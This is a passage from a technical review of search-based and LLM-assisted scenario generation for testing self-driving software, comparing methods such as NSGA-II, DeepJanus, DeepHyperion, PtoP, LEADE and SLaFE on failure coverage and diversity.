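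In a simplified version, the car starts six metres from the crossing point and the pedestrian starts three metres from it. Both are points with no width, and the car never brakes.

| Test | Car speed (m/s) | Walking speed (m/s) | Wait (s) | Closest distance (m) | Car speed at that moment (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| R | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
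| S | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.46 | 2.4 |

P and Q have identical scores, but in P the pedestrian starts walking slowly right away, while in Q they wait and then hurry out. A real car might fail these two tests for different reasons. R and S are almost the same test as P, with a slightly faster car.

None of the four dominates another, so they are all on the Pareto front. If there is room for only three, NSGA-II will normally drop P or Q, since having both adds nothing to the spread of scores. It keeps R and S, so the population's inputs become less varied.

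With two scores, the Pareto front is at most a curve, because for each value of one score, only the best value of the other can be on the front. The failing region is usually an area, such as every result with a distance below one metre and a speed above 1 metre per second, and a curve can't fill an area. In general, with m scores, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions and the failing region has m. Sorokin and colleagues extend this to the inputs, arguing that with n inputs, the tests on the front form a set of at most n − 1 dimensions inside a failing region of n dimensions. In the valet parking case, that set is at most a surface inside a solid block.

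None of this is a problem if the tester wants the front itself, as Arif and colleagues did when they looked for the mildest damage that still lowered a model's performance.

### How much of the failing region did each method cover?

To find out, Sorokin and colleagues first had to know where the failures were. They ran the parking system on a grid of 25 values for each input, which took 25³ = 15,625 simulations, and kept the failing tests as a reference set Z. They then defined the *Coverage Inverted Distance* (CID) of a set A of failures found by some method. In the form they used, it is

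CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) Σ over z in Z of (min over a in A of ‖z − a‖).

CID is the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure that the method found, so lower is better. In the paper's illustration with two separate failing regions, a handful of tests in each region gives a CID of 0.163. Many tests in one region and none in the other give 0.237, and a good spread over both gives 0.084. A near-copy of a failure barely improves the CID because it is hardly closer to any reference failure than the original was.

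The study compared four methods, running each ten times with 2,000 simulations per run. Two were random testing and plain NSGA-II. The third, OMOPSO, moves a swarm of candidates through the input space towards the best positions found so far. The fourth, NSGA-II-D, adds a third score to NSGA-II, the distance from an archive of earlier tests, and replaces the weakest members of each generation with random ones. The table shows the average CID under three definitions of failure.

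| Definition of failure | Share of grid that fails | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II-D | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing had the best average every time. Its lead over NSGA-II stayed at about 0.16, but results varied more between runs when failures were rare. Under the strict definition, that lead was no longer statistically significant. Random testing's lead over NSGA-II-D was significant only under the loose definition.

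Counting failures reverses the ranking. In one run under the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random testing found 89. Random testing's failures were scattered over the failing region, while NSGA-II's were close together. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner, after 3.4 iterations on average under the strict definition, compared with 10 for random testing. So it is the better choice for someone who needs a failure soon and doesn't mind which one.

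Sorokin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, using distorted images of the digit 5. Random testing covered the failing region significantly better than all three alternatives, under every definition. But between 18% and 27% of the reference tests failed in this experiment, so failures were easy to find at random.

### Does the argument hold?

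The argument holds only if the algorithm uses Pareto selection on several numerical scores and the failing region has as many dimensions as there are scores. The second condition fails in some driving tests. If a tool measures the gap between the two vehicles' bodywork and counts only collisions as failures, every failure has a distance of exactly zero. With two scores, the failing region is then a line, which a Pareto front could in principle cover.

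The step from scores to inputs also requires the scores to keep changing as the inputs change. If all the inputs in a block get the best possible value for every score, the whole block is on the front. Sorokin and colleagues partly deal with this by assuming that no input or score is redundant.

A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't really test the argument. The argument is about the front that the search ends with, whereas the experiment counts every failure found along the way. NSGA-II's population held only 40 tests, so at least 389 of the 429 failures were no longer in it at the end. The experiment measures how early the search narrows down to one region. It is good evidence that NSGA-II's failures cluster, but weaker evidence that the front's dimensions are the reason.

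Adding diversity as a score can reward the search for keeping both P and Q. It also moves the front, because new tests in a region score worse as the archive fills with tests from there. Over a long run, the search could therefore pass through the whole failing region, which the dimension argument doesn't rule out. NSGA-II-D closed about 61% of the gap to random testing on the parking system and 44% on the digits, but it never overtook random testing. Since it also replaced weak tests with random ones, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diversity score.

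Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, got a more encouraging result. They tested agents that had learned by trial and error, and added diversity to a search that had previously maximised only the predicted chance of failure. For a parking agent, the median number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10, but the number of distinct kinds of failure rose from 5 to 7. For a self-driving car, distinct kinds rose from 3 to 5.5. A walking robot showed no improvement. Their baseline was the single-objective search, so the results are evidence that diversity helps a search but don't show whether the improved search beats random testing.

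Random testing also needs to find enough failures to cover the different kinds. If a share p of all inputs fail, N random tests find Np failures on average. In the strict parking case that is 2,000 × 0.4% = 8, which is enough to cover a small space reasonably well. Random testing did much worse in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), which presents Biagiola and Tonella's tool INDAGO. There, 100 random tests found about one failure for each of three agents. On the driving agent, random testing reached 10% of the groups of similar failures, while INDAGO's best version reached all of them.

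Random testing can take weeks to find a crash that requires a specific combination of settings. It therefore seems unlikely to match genetic search on scenarios with 180 genes, unless failures are common or another method does most of the searching. *Dynasto* may have found no significant difference between genetic and random search in the number of failure patterns because the search chose only the starting conditions, and reinforcement learning chose the moves that followed.

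### Measuring diversity without knowing where the failures are

CID is impractical for most systems, as Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge. A grid with 25 values for each of ten inputs would take about 95 trillion simulations. Researchers therefore mostly use measures that need only the failures they have found.

The simplest measure of diversity is the average distance between inputs, but it can give a high score to copies of two very different tests. If each test is a single number from 0 to 1, four tests spaced evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.56 apart. Two tests at 0 and two at 1 are on average 0.67 apart, so they score higher despite including only two different tests.

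The choice of distance measure also matters. Sorokin and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. A genetic algorithm looked more diverse than random search on Apollo when measured by straight-line distance. On a lane-keeping system, random search looked more diverse than NSGA-II when measured by Jaccard similarity, which is how much two tests have in common.

Another option is to count *violation types*, as Chen and colleagues and Tian and colleagues do. People judge which crashes share a situation and a driving error. This count is probably closest to what a developer wants, but it depends on how finely the testers divide the crashes. One team might treat rear-end collisions as one type while another splits them into three, so 12 types in one paper and 10 in another aren't comparable.

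Clustering replaces that judgement with an algorithm. Biagiola and Tonella pooled the failures from every method, grouped similar ones into k clusters, and calculated two measures for each method. *Cluster coverage* is the share of clusters in which the method found at least one failure. *Entropy* measures how evenly its failures are distributed:

H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ k,

where pᵢ is the share of the method's failures that fall in cluster i. H is 0 if they are all in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly over all k.

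These two measures can rank the same test suites in opposite orders. For example, with ten clusters, suite X might have five failures in each of two clusters, while suite Y has 91 failures in one cluster and one in each of the other nine.

| Suite | Failures | Clusters reached | Cluster coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 30% |
| Y | 100 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 22% |

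Y covers every cluster that X does and eight more, but its 90 surplus copies give it lower entropy. Y is the better suite for finding causes, even though the copies waste simulations.

This also happens in practice. *SimFusion* (2026) presents a tool that switches between a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. On an emergency braking test, the tool reached 94% of the clusters with an entropy of 43%, while a search that used a surrogate model reached 11% with an entropy of 91%. The 91% figure can't come from the formula above, because a method that reaches 11% of the clusters could score at most 52% if there were 100 clusters, and 68% if there were 1,000. The paper's calculation presumably compares the failures with an even spread over only the clusters that the method reached, which would make entropy an even worse guide to how many clusters the method missed.

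The ranking can also depend on what the researchers cluster. Biagiola and Tonella clustered both the inputs and the paths the agents followed. In their driving tests, each input is the shape of a track. A genetic algorithm found 42 failures, with an entropy of 98% for the tracks but only 13% for the car's paths. Hill climbing, which repeatedly improves one test at a time, found only 11 failures, with entropies of 84% for the tracks and 87% for the paths. The genetic algorithm produced many different tracks on which the car mostly failed in a similar way.

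Bartlett and colleagues saw a similar split with their self-driving car. Rewarding varied inputs raised the entropy of the car's paths from 34% to 72%, while the entropy of the inputs fell from 62% to 57%.

Clustering by behaviour is probably better for a tester looking for separate faults, but different faults can produce the same behaviour. A car that never detects a pedestrian may drive exactly the same path into them as a car that detects them but predicts that they will stop.

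## Which changes to the algorithm keep the search diverse?

To stop near-copies from taking over the population, researchers have tried several methods that don't use an LLM. These methods adjust how readily each scenario mutates, compare new scenarios with a record of old ones, spread out the starting scenarios, or limit how many similar scenarios can survive.

### Mutating weak scenarios more than strong ones

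A plain genetic algorithm gives every scenario the same chance of mutating. In μMOEA, Tian and colleagues make mutation depend on how a scenario's fitness f compares with the rest of the population:

PM = min{k₂ (f_max − f) / (f_mean − f_min), k₄}.

Here f_max, f_min and f_mean are the highest, lowest and average fitness, and higher is better. In an example with k₂ = 0.6 and k₄ = 1, a population has fitness values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 5, so the denominator is 3.

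| Fitness | Before the cap | PM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 × 6/3 = 1.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.6 × 0/3 = 0 | 0 |

The algorithm always mutates the worst scenario and never mutates the best. In crossover, two scenarios swap road users. A pair is more likely to do this if it includes a high-scoring scenario, so the best scenario's vehicles spread through the population.

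μMOEA also varies the size of each mutation. If a road user scores well on either goal, μMOEA changes it slightly, for example by making an oncoming vehicle set off a little earlier. A truck that never came near the ego vehicle might get a completely new sequence of manoeuvres.

Although PM is called a probability, μMOEA doesn't draw a random number. It mutates a scenario if PM reaches a threshold, which it recalculates for each generation:

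threshold = c₁(f_max − f_mean) + m₁(f_mean − f_min).

If c₁ and m₁ are both 0.1, the threshold for the population above is 0.6, so the scenarios with fitness 2 and 4 mutate. If the population later converges to 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3, the four PM values stay the same but the threshold falls to 0.06. The third scenario now also mutates, which should help the population spread out again.

The paper gives no values for c₁ and m₁. The threshold also depends on the units of fitness, but PM doesn't, so with fitness values of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the threshold in the example would be 6 and nothing would ever mutate. Tian and colleagues presumably rescale the fitness first. They also don't explain how they combine closeness and diversity into the single number f. Adding them together would bring back the weighting problem that Pareto selection avoids. The formula also divides by zero if every scenario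 has the same fitness, which is when the population most needs to change.

Srinivas and Patnaik (1994) used a similar rule long before μMOEA, in *Adaptive Probabilities of Crossover and Mutation in Genetic Algorithms*. Under such a rule, a best solution that never mutates can multiply until it fills the population, so they gave every solution a minimum mutation rate of 0.005. Tian and colleagues mention no such minimum. On most of the mathematical functions that Srinivas and Patnaik tried, their algorithm got stuck less often than a standard one. But they were looking for a single best solution rather than the many different failures a tester wants.

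The rule can even make the search less diverse. Suppose a population has three near-copies of one near miss, with fitness values of 7.8, 7.9 and 8, and one unrelated scenario with a fitness of 2. The near-copies get a PM of 0.03 or less, and the unrelated scenario gets 0.81. With the same threshold of 0.6, the search leaves the near-copies alone and changes the only scenario that might have led it away from that near miss. The search can avoid this only if the fitness function already gives near-copies a low score for diversity.

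μMOEA's adaptive rules probably do little for variety by themselves. When Tian and colleagues removed the LLM's restarts but kept these rules, the tool found six violation types, the same number as MOSAT, which uses a fixed threshold. No experiment has tested μMOEA without the adaptive rules.

### Keeping an archive and adding new scenarios

A search can also return to a failure it found long ago, because the population holds only recent scenarios. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) call this cycling. Their tool, DeepJanus, prevents it by adding an archive to NSGA-II.

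DeepJanus evolves pairs of similar inputs to find pairs where the system handles one input correctly and fails on the other. For a lane-keeping car, these might be two almost identical roads, where the car stays in its lane on one and drifts out on the other. Such pairs show where the region of failing inputs begins.

When the search finds one of these pairs, it measures the distance to the nearest pair in the archive. If the distance is above a threshold, the new pair enters the archive. Otherwise, it replaces its neighbour only if its two members are more similar to each other than the neighbour's are. This stops variants of one failure from filling the archive, however many the search produces. For roads, the distance measures how much one road would have to change to match the other, and the threshold was 35.

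The distance to the nearest archived pair also counts towards fitness. An exact copy of an archived pair therefore gets a diversity score of zero, which it would not necessarily get from the average distance used in μMOEA. Riccio and Tonella added this score after the search got stuck in early experiments and covered only a tiny part of the boundary.

Testers have to choose the threshold, and a value that suits one system may be useless for another. DeepJanus used 35 for roads but 4 for images of handwritten digits. The archive rejects distinct failures if the threshold is too high and admits near-copies if it is too low. Riccio and Tonella recommend starting just above the smallest distance in a random set of diverse inputs, then adjusting the threshold based on how large the archive grows. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead chose its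 threshold, 4.5, by checking how well the resulting tests covered a map of test features. Both methods need trial searches, which take time if every test is a simulation.

An archive can't help much if the whole population is stuck in one region. DeepJanus therefore also uses *repopulation*, which replaces some of the worst scenarios in each generation with new ones. It creates these from starting inputs, called seeds, and prioritizes seeds that haven't yet led to anything in the archive. It could replace up to 2 of the 12 pairs per generation in the lane-keeping experiments, and up to 10 of 100 in the digit experiments.

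The inputs that repopulation adds are usually far from causing a failure, so a search that ranked inputs only by closeness to failure would discard most of them immediately. Repopulation therefore depends on the diversity score to keep them long enough to improve. It also requires extra simulations. DeepJanus could add up to 200 new pairs of inputs over the 100 generations of a lane-keeping search, and some of them would never lead to a failure.

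We don't know how much repopulation contributes, because Riccio and Tonella never ran DeepJanus without it. We can't work it out from Sorokin and colleagues' results for NSGA-II-D either, because that algorithm combined replacement with an archive. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses an archive outside driving, to test software built on LLMs.

Pushing the search away from earlier tests can also push it towards unrealistic ones. For the better of two lane-keeping systems, DeepJanus found 142 boundary roads on which the car failed, and 141 of them had bends sharper than American road-design guidelines allow. Riccio and Tonella consider this a sign that the system is good, which is reasonable because only one of these failures was on a road within the guidelines.

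### Spreading out the starting scenarios

A search that starts with varied scenarios can explore more regions before it converges on one. In *Dynasto*, where reinforcement learning controls the other traffic, adding a search over starting conditions found about 22% more groups of similar failures.

Random scenarios often leave gaps and clusters. *Latin hypercube sampling* reduces both by dividing the range of each parameter into equal slices and using each slice once. With 20 scenarios and speeds from 0 to 20 metres per second, one scenario has a speed between 0 and 1, another between 1 and 2, and so on. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) creates its first population this way. Latin hypercube sampling spreads out each parameter separately, so it can still miss combinations such as a fast car with a slow pedestrian.

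An LLM can also write the first scenarios, but a simple distance rule may be enough. *Adaptive random testing* generates several random candidates and runs the one that is farthest from everything tested so far. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, use it in a tool called PtoP. If T is the set of scenarios already run and C is the set of candidates, the next scenario is

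c* = the c in C that maximises (min over t in T of dist(c, t)).

For example, suppose each scenario is a single number from 0 to 1 and the tool has already tried 0.1 and 0.5. If the new candidates are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the tool runs 0.9, because it is 0.4 away from its nearest earlier test, while 0.3 is only 0.2 away and 0.6 only 0.1. If failures lie in blocks or strips, spread-out tests should reach them sooner than tests that sometimes land next to each other. Choosing a candidate this way takes little compute because it requires no simulation.

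Choosing the farthest of a few random candidates should work less well with many parameters, because random scenarios are then all about equally far apart. PtoP places 20 road users, each with two coordinates and a heading, for a total of 60 parameters. If each parameter varied independently from 0 to 1, two random scenarios would be about 3.2 apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. The farthest candidate would therefore be only slightly farther away than the others.

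PtoP then makes the chosen scenario more dangerous with *Stein variational gradient descent* (SVGD). This method moves a set of points, called particles, towards high values of a function while pushing them away from each other. Here each particle is the starting position and heading of one road user relative to the ego vehicle, and PtoP moves five of them per scenario. The function is a learned model h that predicts how dangerous a starting position is. Collisions alone would give it too few examples, so PtoP trains it after each run on a near-miss score based on distance, heading and closing speed. Each step moves particle xᵢ by

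ε × (1/N) Σⱼ [τ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ∇h(xⱼ) + β ∇ⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ)],

where N is the number of particles, ε sets the step size, and k is close to 1 for nearby particles and close to 0 for distant ones. The part with τ moves the particle in the direction that makes it and its neighbours more dangerous. The part with β pushes it away from those neighbours. If two cyclists start 10 and 12 metres ahead of the car and h is highest at 11 metres, the first part draws them together and the second keeps them apart. A separate rule keeps them at least one lane width from each other.

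The repulsion works between road users in the same scenario, so it can't stop PtoP from generating almost the same scenario twice. Only the adaptive random step compares a scenario with earlier ones.

Once the scenario starts, another program steers the road users. Liang and colleagues mostly used KING, which adjusts the road users' movements step by step to increase the danger. They tested Apollo 8.0 on four maps in the CARLA simulator, with 400 runs per map, and repeated everything four times. A violation could be a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light or stopping for more than 15 seconds with a clear path ahead.

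They compared PtoP with KING, started from random scenarios, with their own version of MOSAT, and with GARL, which combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning. They also tested two altered versions of PtoP. The table averages each method's results over the four maps. Parameter distance is the average distance between violating scenarios, and map coverage is the share of the map's starting points that road users near the ego vehicle occupied in those scenarios.

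| Method | Runs with a violation | Parameter distance | Map coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtoP | 22.8% | 0.321 | 48.7% |
| PtoP with random seeds instead of adaptive ones | 19.7% | 0.296 | 46.5% |
| PtoP with a genetic algorithm instead of adaptive seeds and SVGD | 20.2% | 0.292 | 39.2% |
| KING with random starts | 19.9% | 0.294 | 43.0% |
| MOSAT | 19.1% | 0.292 | 38.5% |
| GARL | 18.9% | 0.293 | 38.0% |

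PtoP has the best average on all three measures, and every method ran for six hours. The paper reports that PtoP improves the violation rate by "up to 27.68%", but this is the relative increase on one map, where the rate was 23.06% for PtoP and 18.06% for GARL.

The version with random seeds still uses SVGD and KING, yet it found violations about as often as KING with random starts. SVGD therefore added almost nothing to the violation rate until Liang and colleagues combined it with adaptive seeds. They didn't test adaptive seeds without SVGD, so the simple distance rule may have produced most of the improvement. The genetic algorithm also did little better than random starts.

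These results are less conclusive about diversity. The adaptive seeds maximise distance between scenarios, so it's not surprising that PtoP scores well on distance. Average distance can also be high when some scenarios are copies of each other, and the comparison doesn't count violation types. The map coverage figures are also inconsistent. On the rural map, PtoP's average coverage is 24 percentage points higher than MOSAT's, but the paper's 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 1.7 to 9.6.

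PtoP's lead in the violation rate was statistically significant on three of the four maps against MOSAT and GARL, and on two against KING. With only four repetitions, even these results are somewhat uncertain.

SVGD can also lose diversity with the wrong settings. When Liang and colleagues raised τ from 1 to 5, the particles collapsed into one region and road users piled up unrealistically. Using 20 particles instead of five on the motorway map lowered the parameter distance from 0.317 to 0.25, below that of every method in the table.

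### Keeping the best scenario of each kind

The *MAP-Elites* algorithm (Mouret and Clune, 2015) makes scenarios compete only with similar ones, so near-copies of one scenario don't push out the others. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied it to testing deep learning systems. Riccio and Tonella, who created DeepJanus, also worked on DeepHyperion.

To use DeepHyperion, the tester chooses a few features, such as the number of turns in a road and the radius of its sharpest bend. These features form a grid, and each cell keeps only the test that came closest to a failure. DeepHyperion repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates its test slightly, runs the new test and calculates which cell it belongs in. The new test stays if that cell is empty or if it came closer to a failure than the test already there. A road that nearly causes a failure can't replace a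 road with twice as many turns, even if the second road is much easier to drive, because the two are in different cells.

This would solve the TwoMax problem, in which the two best strings are all zeros and all ones. Suppose the strings have 30 digits and the feature is the number of ones, which gives 31 cells. A string with 15 ones has the worst possible score, but it keeps its place because it competes only with other strings that have 15 ones. The search can therefore move from all zeros to all ones by changing one or two digits at a time.

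Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus on a lane-keeping car, running each tool ten times for ten hours. With the best pair of features, DeepHyperion found failures in an average of 53.4 cells, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. With every pair of features, it found at least 139.8 failures per run, compared with 5.2 for DeepJanus. On handwritten digits, DeepHyperion found more than 1,000 failures per run and DeepJanus found 43.

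The comparison favours DeepHyperion partly because it counts cells with failures, which is close to what DeepHyperion is designed to maximise. DeepJanus also searches for pairs on the boundary and discards those that are too similar, so a low failure count is partly intended. Even so, the gap is very large, and DeepHyperion's failures were also significantly farther apart on the grid for four of the five pairs of features.

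The main drawback is the work of choosing features. Zohdinasab and colleagues labelled 630 digits and 440 roads by hand, then looked for measurements that matched their labels. They found a measurement of a digit's discontinuity that had a correlation of 0.90 with the labels, but the best one for smoothness reached only 0.05, so they dropped that feature. Choosing features for traffic scenarios would probably be harder, since a tester might need to describe the road, the manoeuvres of several vehicles and the order in which they arrive.

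The grid also grows quickly as features are added. With 25 cells per feature, two features give 625 cells, three give 15,625 and five give almost 10 million. A tool that can run 3,700 scenarios a day would leave the larger grids mostly empty. Even with two features, DeepHyperion filled at most about 112 cells on average in the lane-keeping tests, although some of the remaining cells may have been impossible to fill.

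The best pair of features described how the car drove: how much its steering varied and its average distance from the centre of the lane. These features separate different kinds of driving, but the second is close to the definition of failure, which is leaving the lane, so it is not very useful to learn that failures are more likely when the distance is large. A developer would learn more about where the car is unsafe from features of the road, but the grid for turns and sharpest bends showed no clear region where failures were likely.

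*Niching* offers similar protection without fixed cells. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, group similar scenarios into species and preserve each species, so that the population can explore several kinds of danger at once. The usual algorithm judges similarity by the scenarios' parameters, but scenarios with very different parameters can end in almost the same way. For example, a cyclist who starts 30 metres from a crossing at 5 metres per second and one who starts 48 metres away at 8 metres per second both arrive after six seconds. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore compare the angles between the vehicles when they are closest. By that measure, the two cyclists could belong to the same species, while one approaching from the opposite side would belong to another.

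## How does an LLM write the first generation of tests?

A tester can ask an LLM to write the first scenarios instead of generating them at random. The LLM receives a working example, an explanation of its parts and a request for several new scenarios that would challenge the driving system. The search then runs and evolves these scenarios as usual.

The starting scenarios matter because simulation is slow. At LEADE's 23 seconds per scenario, a generation of six takes over two minutes. In a random generation, every road user might stay at least 35 metres from the ego vehicle. The scores then give the search little guidance, because a van 35 metres away on a parallel street is no closer to causing a crash than one 80 metres away. The search may need several generations to get vehicles into the ego vehicle's path. In LEADE's experiments, the first violation took 39 minutes to find with random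 starts and 11 with LLM-written ones. The 28 minutes saved are a small part of a day-long run, but almost half the time of a developer who tests each new build for an hour.

### What the LLM receives

Ordinary simulator code is long and has awkward syntax, which makes it harder for an LLM to understand. Tian and colleagues therefore had LEADE describe scenarios in AVUnit, a compact test language in which a position is a lane number and a distance from the start of that lane.

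The first version of LEADE, from June 2024, takes its example scenario from a dashcam clip of ordinary traffic in San Francisco. An LLM describes the road, the surroundings and the road users from a series of frames. A language parser turns the description into a structured list, with entries such as a truck approaching from the left front. Fixed rules then pick a matching road on the simulator's map and place the road users on it. For example, if the car in the clip turned right, the ego vehicle's destination must be in a lane to the right of the junction.

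LEADE's prompt has two parts. The first contains the example and explains its keywords. A vehicle needs a type, a starting state, a list of waypoints and a final state. Each state must include a position, while speed and heading are optional. The second part instructs GPT-4 to act as an expert in testing driving systems and write a set number of new, different scenarios that challenge the system. It also lists the available lanes, their lengths and the speed limits for vehicles and pedestrians. Five of the researchers wrote candidate prompts separately, tried them on a small scale and built the final version from the best ones.

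This prompt doesn't specify what makes a scenario challenging, but the μMOEA prompt does. In it, Tian and colleagues require the other road users to disturb the ego vehicle's path, take different paths from each other and use different lanes. That rules out three cars harmlessly following one another past the junction. But the requirements seem to apply within a single scenario, so six scenarios could all meet them and still be almost identical.

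LEADE then checks the new programs against the rules it uses for mutated scenarios and sends any that break the rules back to the LLM for repair.

### A short example

The following prompt is an invented, shortened version of such a request:

> You test self-driving software. Here is a working test: (example program). In it, L14@40 means 40 metres from the start of lane 14, and v8 means 8 metres per second. Each road user has a list of positions and speeds. The ego vehicle has only a start and a destination. Write six new tests that make it hard for the ego vehicle to finish its route safely. Other road users should cross its path, and no two should take the same route. Use lanes 10 to 18 and keep each position within the length of its lane. Vehicles can go up to 14 metres per second and pedestrians up to 3.

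One of the six tests might look like this:

```
conditions   dusk, light rain
ego          L12@20  ->  L17@40
van          L14@40 v8   ->  L15@50 v8
motorcycle   L13@5 v11   ->  L16@50 v11
pedestrian   L17@5 v4    ->  L18@5 v4
```

Suppose lanes 13 and 14 run side by side, are both 60 metres long and end at the junction where the ego vehicle turns left. The van reaches the junction after 2.5 seconds and the motorcycle after 5. If the ego vehicle starts to turn as soon as the van has passed, it may hit the motorcycle, which the van could have hidden from its sensors. If it misses the motorcycle, it meets a pedestrian on the road it is turning into.

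The pedestrian's speed is 4 metres per second, which is over the limit, so the check rejects the program. The LLM might then lower the speed to 2 and leave the rest unchanged.

A random generator would rarely produce this test. If it chose each vehicle's lane from the same nine, it would put the van in lane 14 and the motorcycle in lane 13 once in 81 tries on average. It would still have to choose suitable speeds and starting positions.

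### Cost and errors

In the LEADE experiments, a request to GPT-4 took about 40 seconds and returned six scenarios on average, or about 7 seconds per scenario. The whole request took less time than two simulations, so it is worthwhile if it avoids even one unproductive generation.

LLMs also make mistakes in this work. Zhao and colleagues list physically impossible paths, code that doesn't run, and different simulator settings in response to identical prompts. Most of these errors do little harm in a starting test, because a bad scenario adds only one more request or 23 seconds of simulation, and the LLM doesn't determine whether Apollo passed. Variation between answers may even help by giving the search different places to start, but researchers must then save the programs to repeat an experiment exactly.

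A harder problem is that safety engineers need to trace where a test came from. Zhao and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires this, but that an LLM often can't justify why it produced a scenario. It can write an explanation if asked, but this may not be the real reason.

Starting from an existing document partly solves this problem, because each test then has a known origin. The document can be a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong. The survey describes a case at the chipmaker Qualcomm where hazard analysis with LLMs identified 20% more hazardous scenarios for automatic emergency braking than manual analysis did. Other tools start from traffic laws or accident reports.

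### Starting from traffic laws

The tool SLaFE turns the text of a traffic law into a starting scene. It uses OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini in two stages, as described in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model first lists who is present at the moment of a violation, what each of them is doing and what the ego vehicle does wrong. It then uses that list to answer five separate questions, and the answers form a *violation feature vector*.

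For a law against driving over a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it, the vector might contain:

| Part of the vector | Value |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's intention | drive straight on |
| Place of the violation | crosswalk |
| What other road users must be doing | a pedestrian is walking |
| Ego vehicle's position relative to that place | on it |
| What the map must contain | a crosswalk |

Ordinary code then builds the scene by routing the ego vehicle over a crosswalk and putting a walking pedestrian there. The traffic lights follow their normal cycle if the ego vehicle's task is to pass an intersection, and stay green if its task is to park. In LEADE the LLM chooses every lane and speed, whereas in SLaFE it only sets the conditions that the scene must meet.

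SLaFE evolves these scenes with a score based on area:

score = |R_D ∩ R_T| / |R_D|,

where R_D is the area that the ego vehicle can currently reach and R_T is the area where it would break the law. If it can reach 100 square metres and 20 of them are on the crosswalk, the score is 0.2. Mutation can raise the score by placing another vehicle in the legal area. If that vehicle blocks 50 square metres, the score rises to 20/50, or 0.4. Mutation can also change the behaviour of vehicles that block the way to the crosswalk. Each law has its own population, but a scene that scores well for a related law joins that law's population too.

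Liu and colleagues tested SLaFE on Apollo 7.0 with three Chinese and seven American laws. They gave each tool three hours of computing time. SLaFE found violations of all ten laws. VioHawk, a 2024 tool that also steers the ego vehicle towards areas where it would break a law, found violations of nine. None of the other five tools found violations of more than three laws, but some of them look mainly for collisions. The table shows the time to a violation in minutes and seconds.

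| Law | SLaFE | VioHawk |
|---|---|---|
| Don't cross an intersection on red | 3:24 | 10:10 |
| On yellow, cross only if already past the stop line | 2:35 | 3:19 |
| Don't hinder vehicles in the next lane when overtaking | 20:28 | 20:57 |
| Don't drive over a crosswalk where another vehicle has stopped | 2:11 | not found |
| Don't drive over a crosswalk when a pedestrian is at it | 3:29 | 5:22 |
| Don't park on a crosswalk | 1:46 | 9:25 |
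| Don't park within 20 feet of a crosswalk | 7:39 | 6:47 |
| Don't park within 30 feet of a traffic light | 1:20 | 14:03 |
| Don't park within 30 feet of a stop sign | 3:26 | 3:29 |
| Don't enter an intersection when a pedestrian is crossing on the side you are turning into | 4:21 | 7:22 |

SLaFE took 5.1 minutes on average and VioHawk took 9.0, but VioHawk's average excludes the law for which it found nothing. Over the other nine laws, SLaFE averaged 5.4 minutes.

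The times for individual laws are hard to compare because SLaFE works on all ten laws together, and Liu and colleagues measured each time from the previous violation. SLaFE may therefore have been evolving scenes for parking near a traffic light long before the 1 minute 20 seconds recorded for that law began. The totals are a fairer comparison. SLaFE took 51 minutes for ten laws, and VioHawk took 81 minutes for nine, not counting its failed attempt. The paper gives only one time per law, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

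The LLM probably contributed little to SLaFE's speed. Every tool started from ten scenes suited to the laws, so the experiment doesn't compare LLM-based starting scenes with random ones. SLaFE was also faster than VioHawk on a separate dataset where people had written the starting scenes.

Sharing scenes between laws seems to matter much more. In the only experiment that removed part of SLaFE, Liu and colleagues turned off this sharing but kept the LLM. SLaFE then found violations of nine laws and took 8.6 minutes on average, almost the same as VioHawk, and failed on the same law. With sharing, it had found a violation of that law by reusing scenes it had evolved for the traffic-light laws. The LLM's main benefit is that nobody has to translate each law into code by hand.

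The wording of the requests made a large difference to how accurately the LLM did this. Two researchers agreed on the correct vector for each law and compared four ways of asking:

| Method | Laws converted correctly |
|---|---|
| One prompt, straight from the law to the vector | 7 of 10 |
| One prompt that asks for the list first and then the vector | 1 of 10 |
| Two stages, with one question for the whole vector | 3 of 10 |
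| Two stages, with a separate question for each part | 10 of 10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that writing the list first helps, but adding the list alone lowered the number of correct laws from seven to three or fewer. The number rose only when they also asked about each part separately, so the separate questions may explain most of the improvement. They didn't try separate questions without the list, which would have settled this.

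### Starting from accident reports

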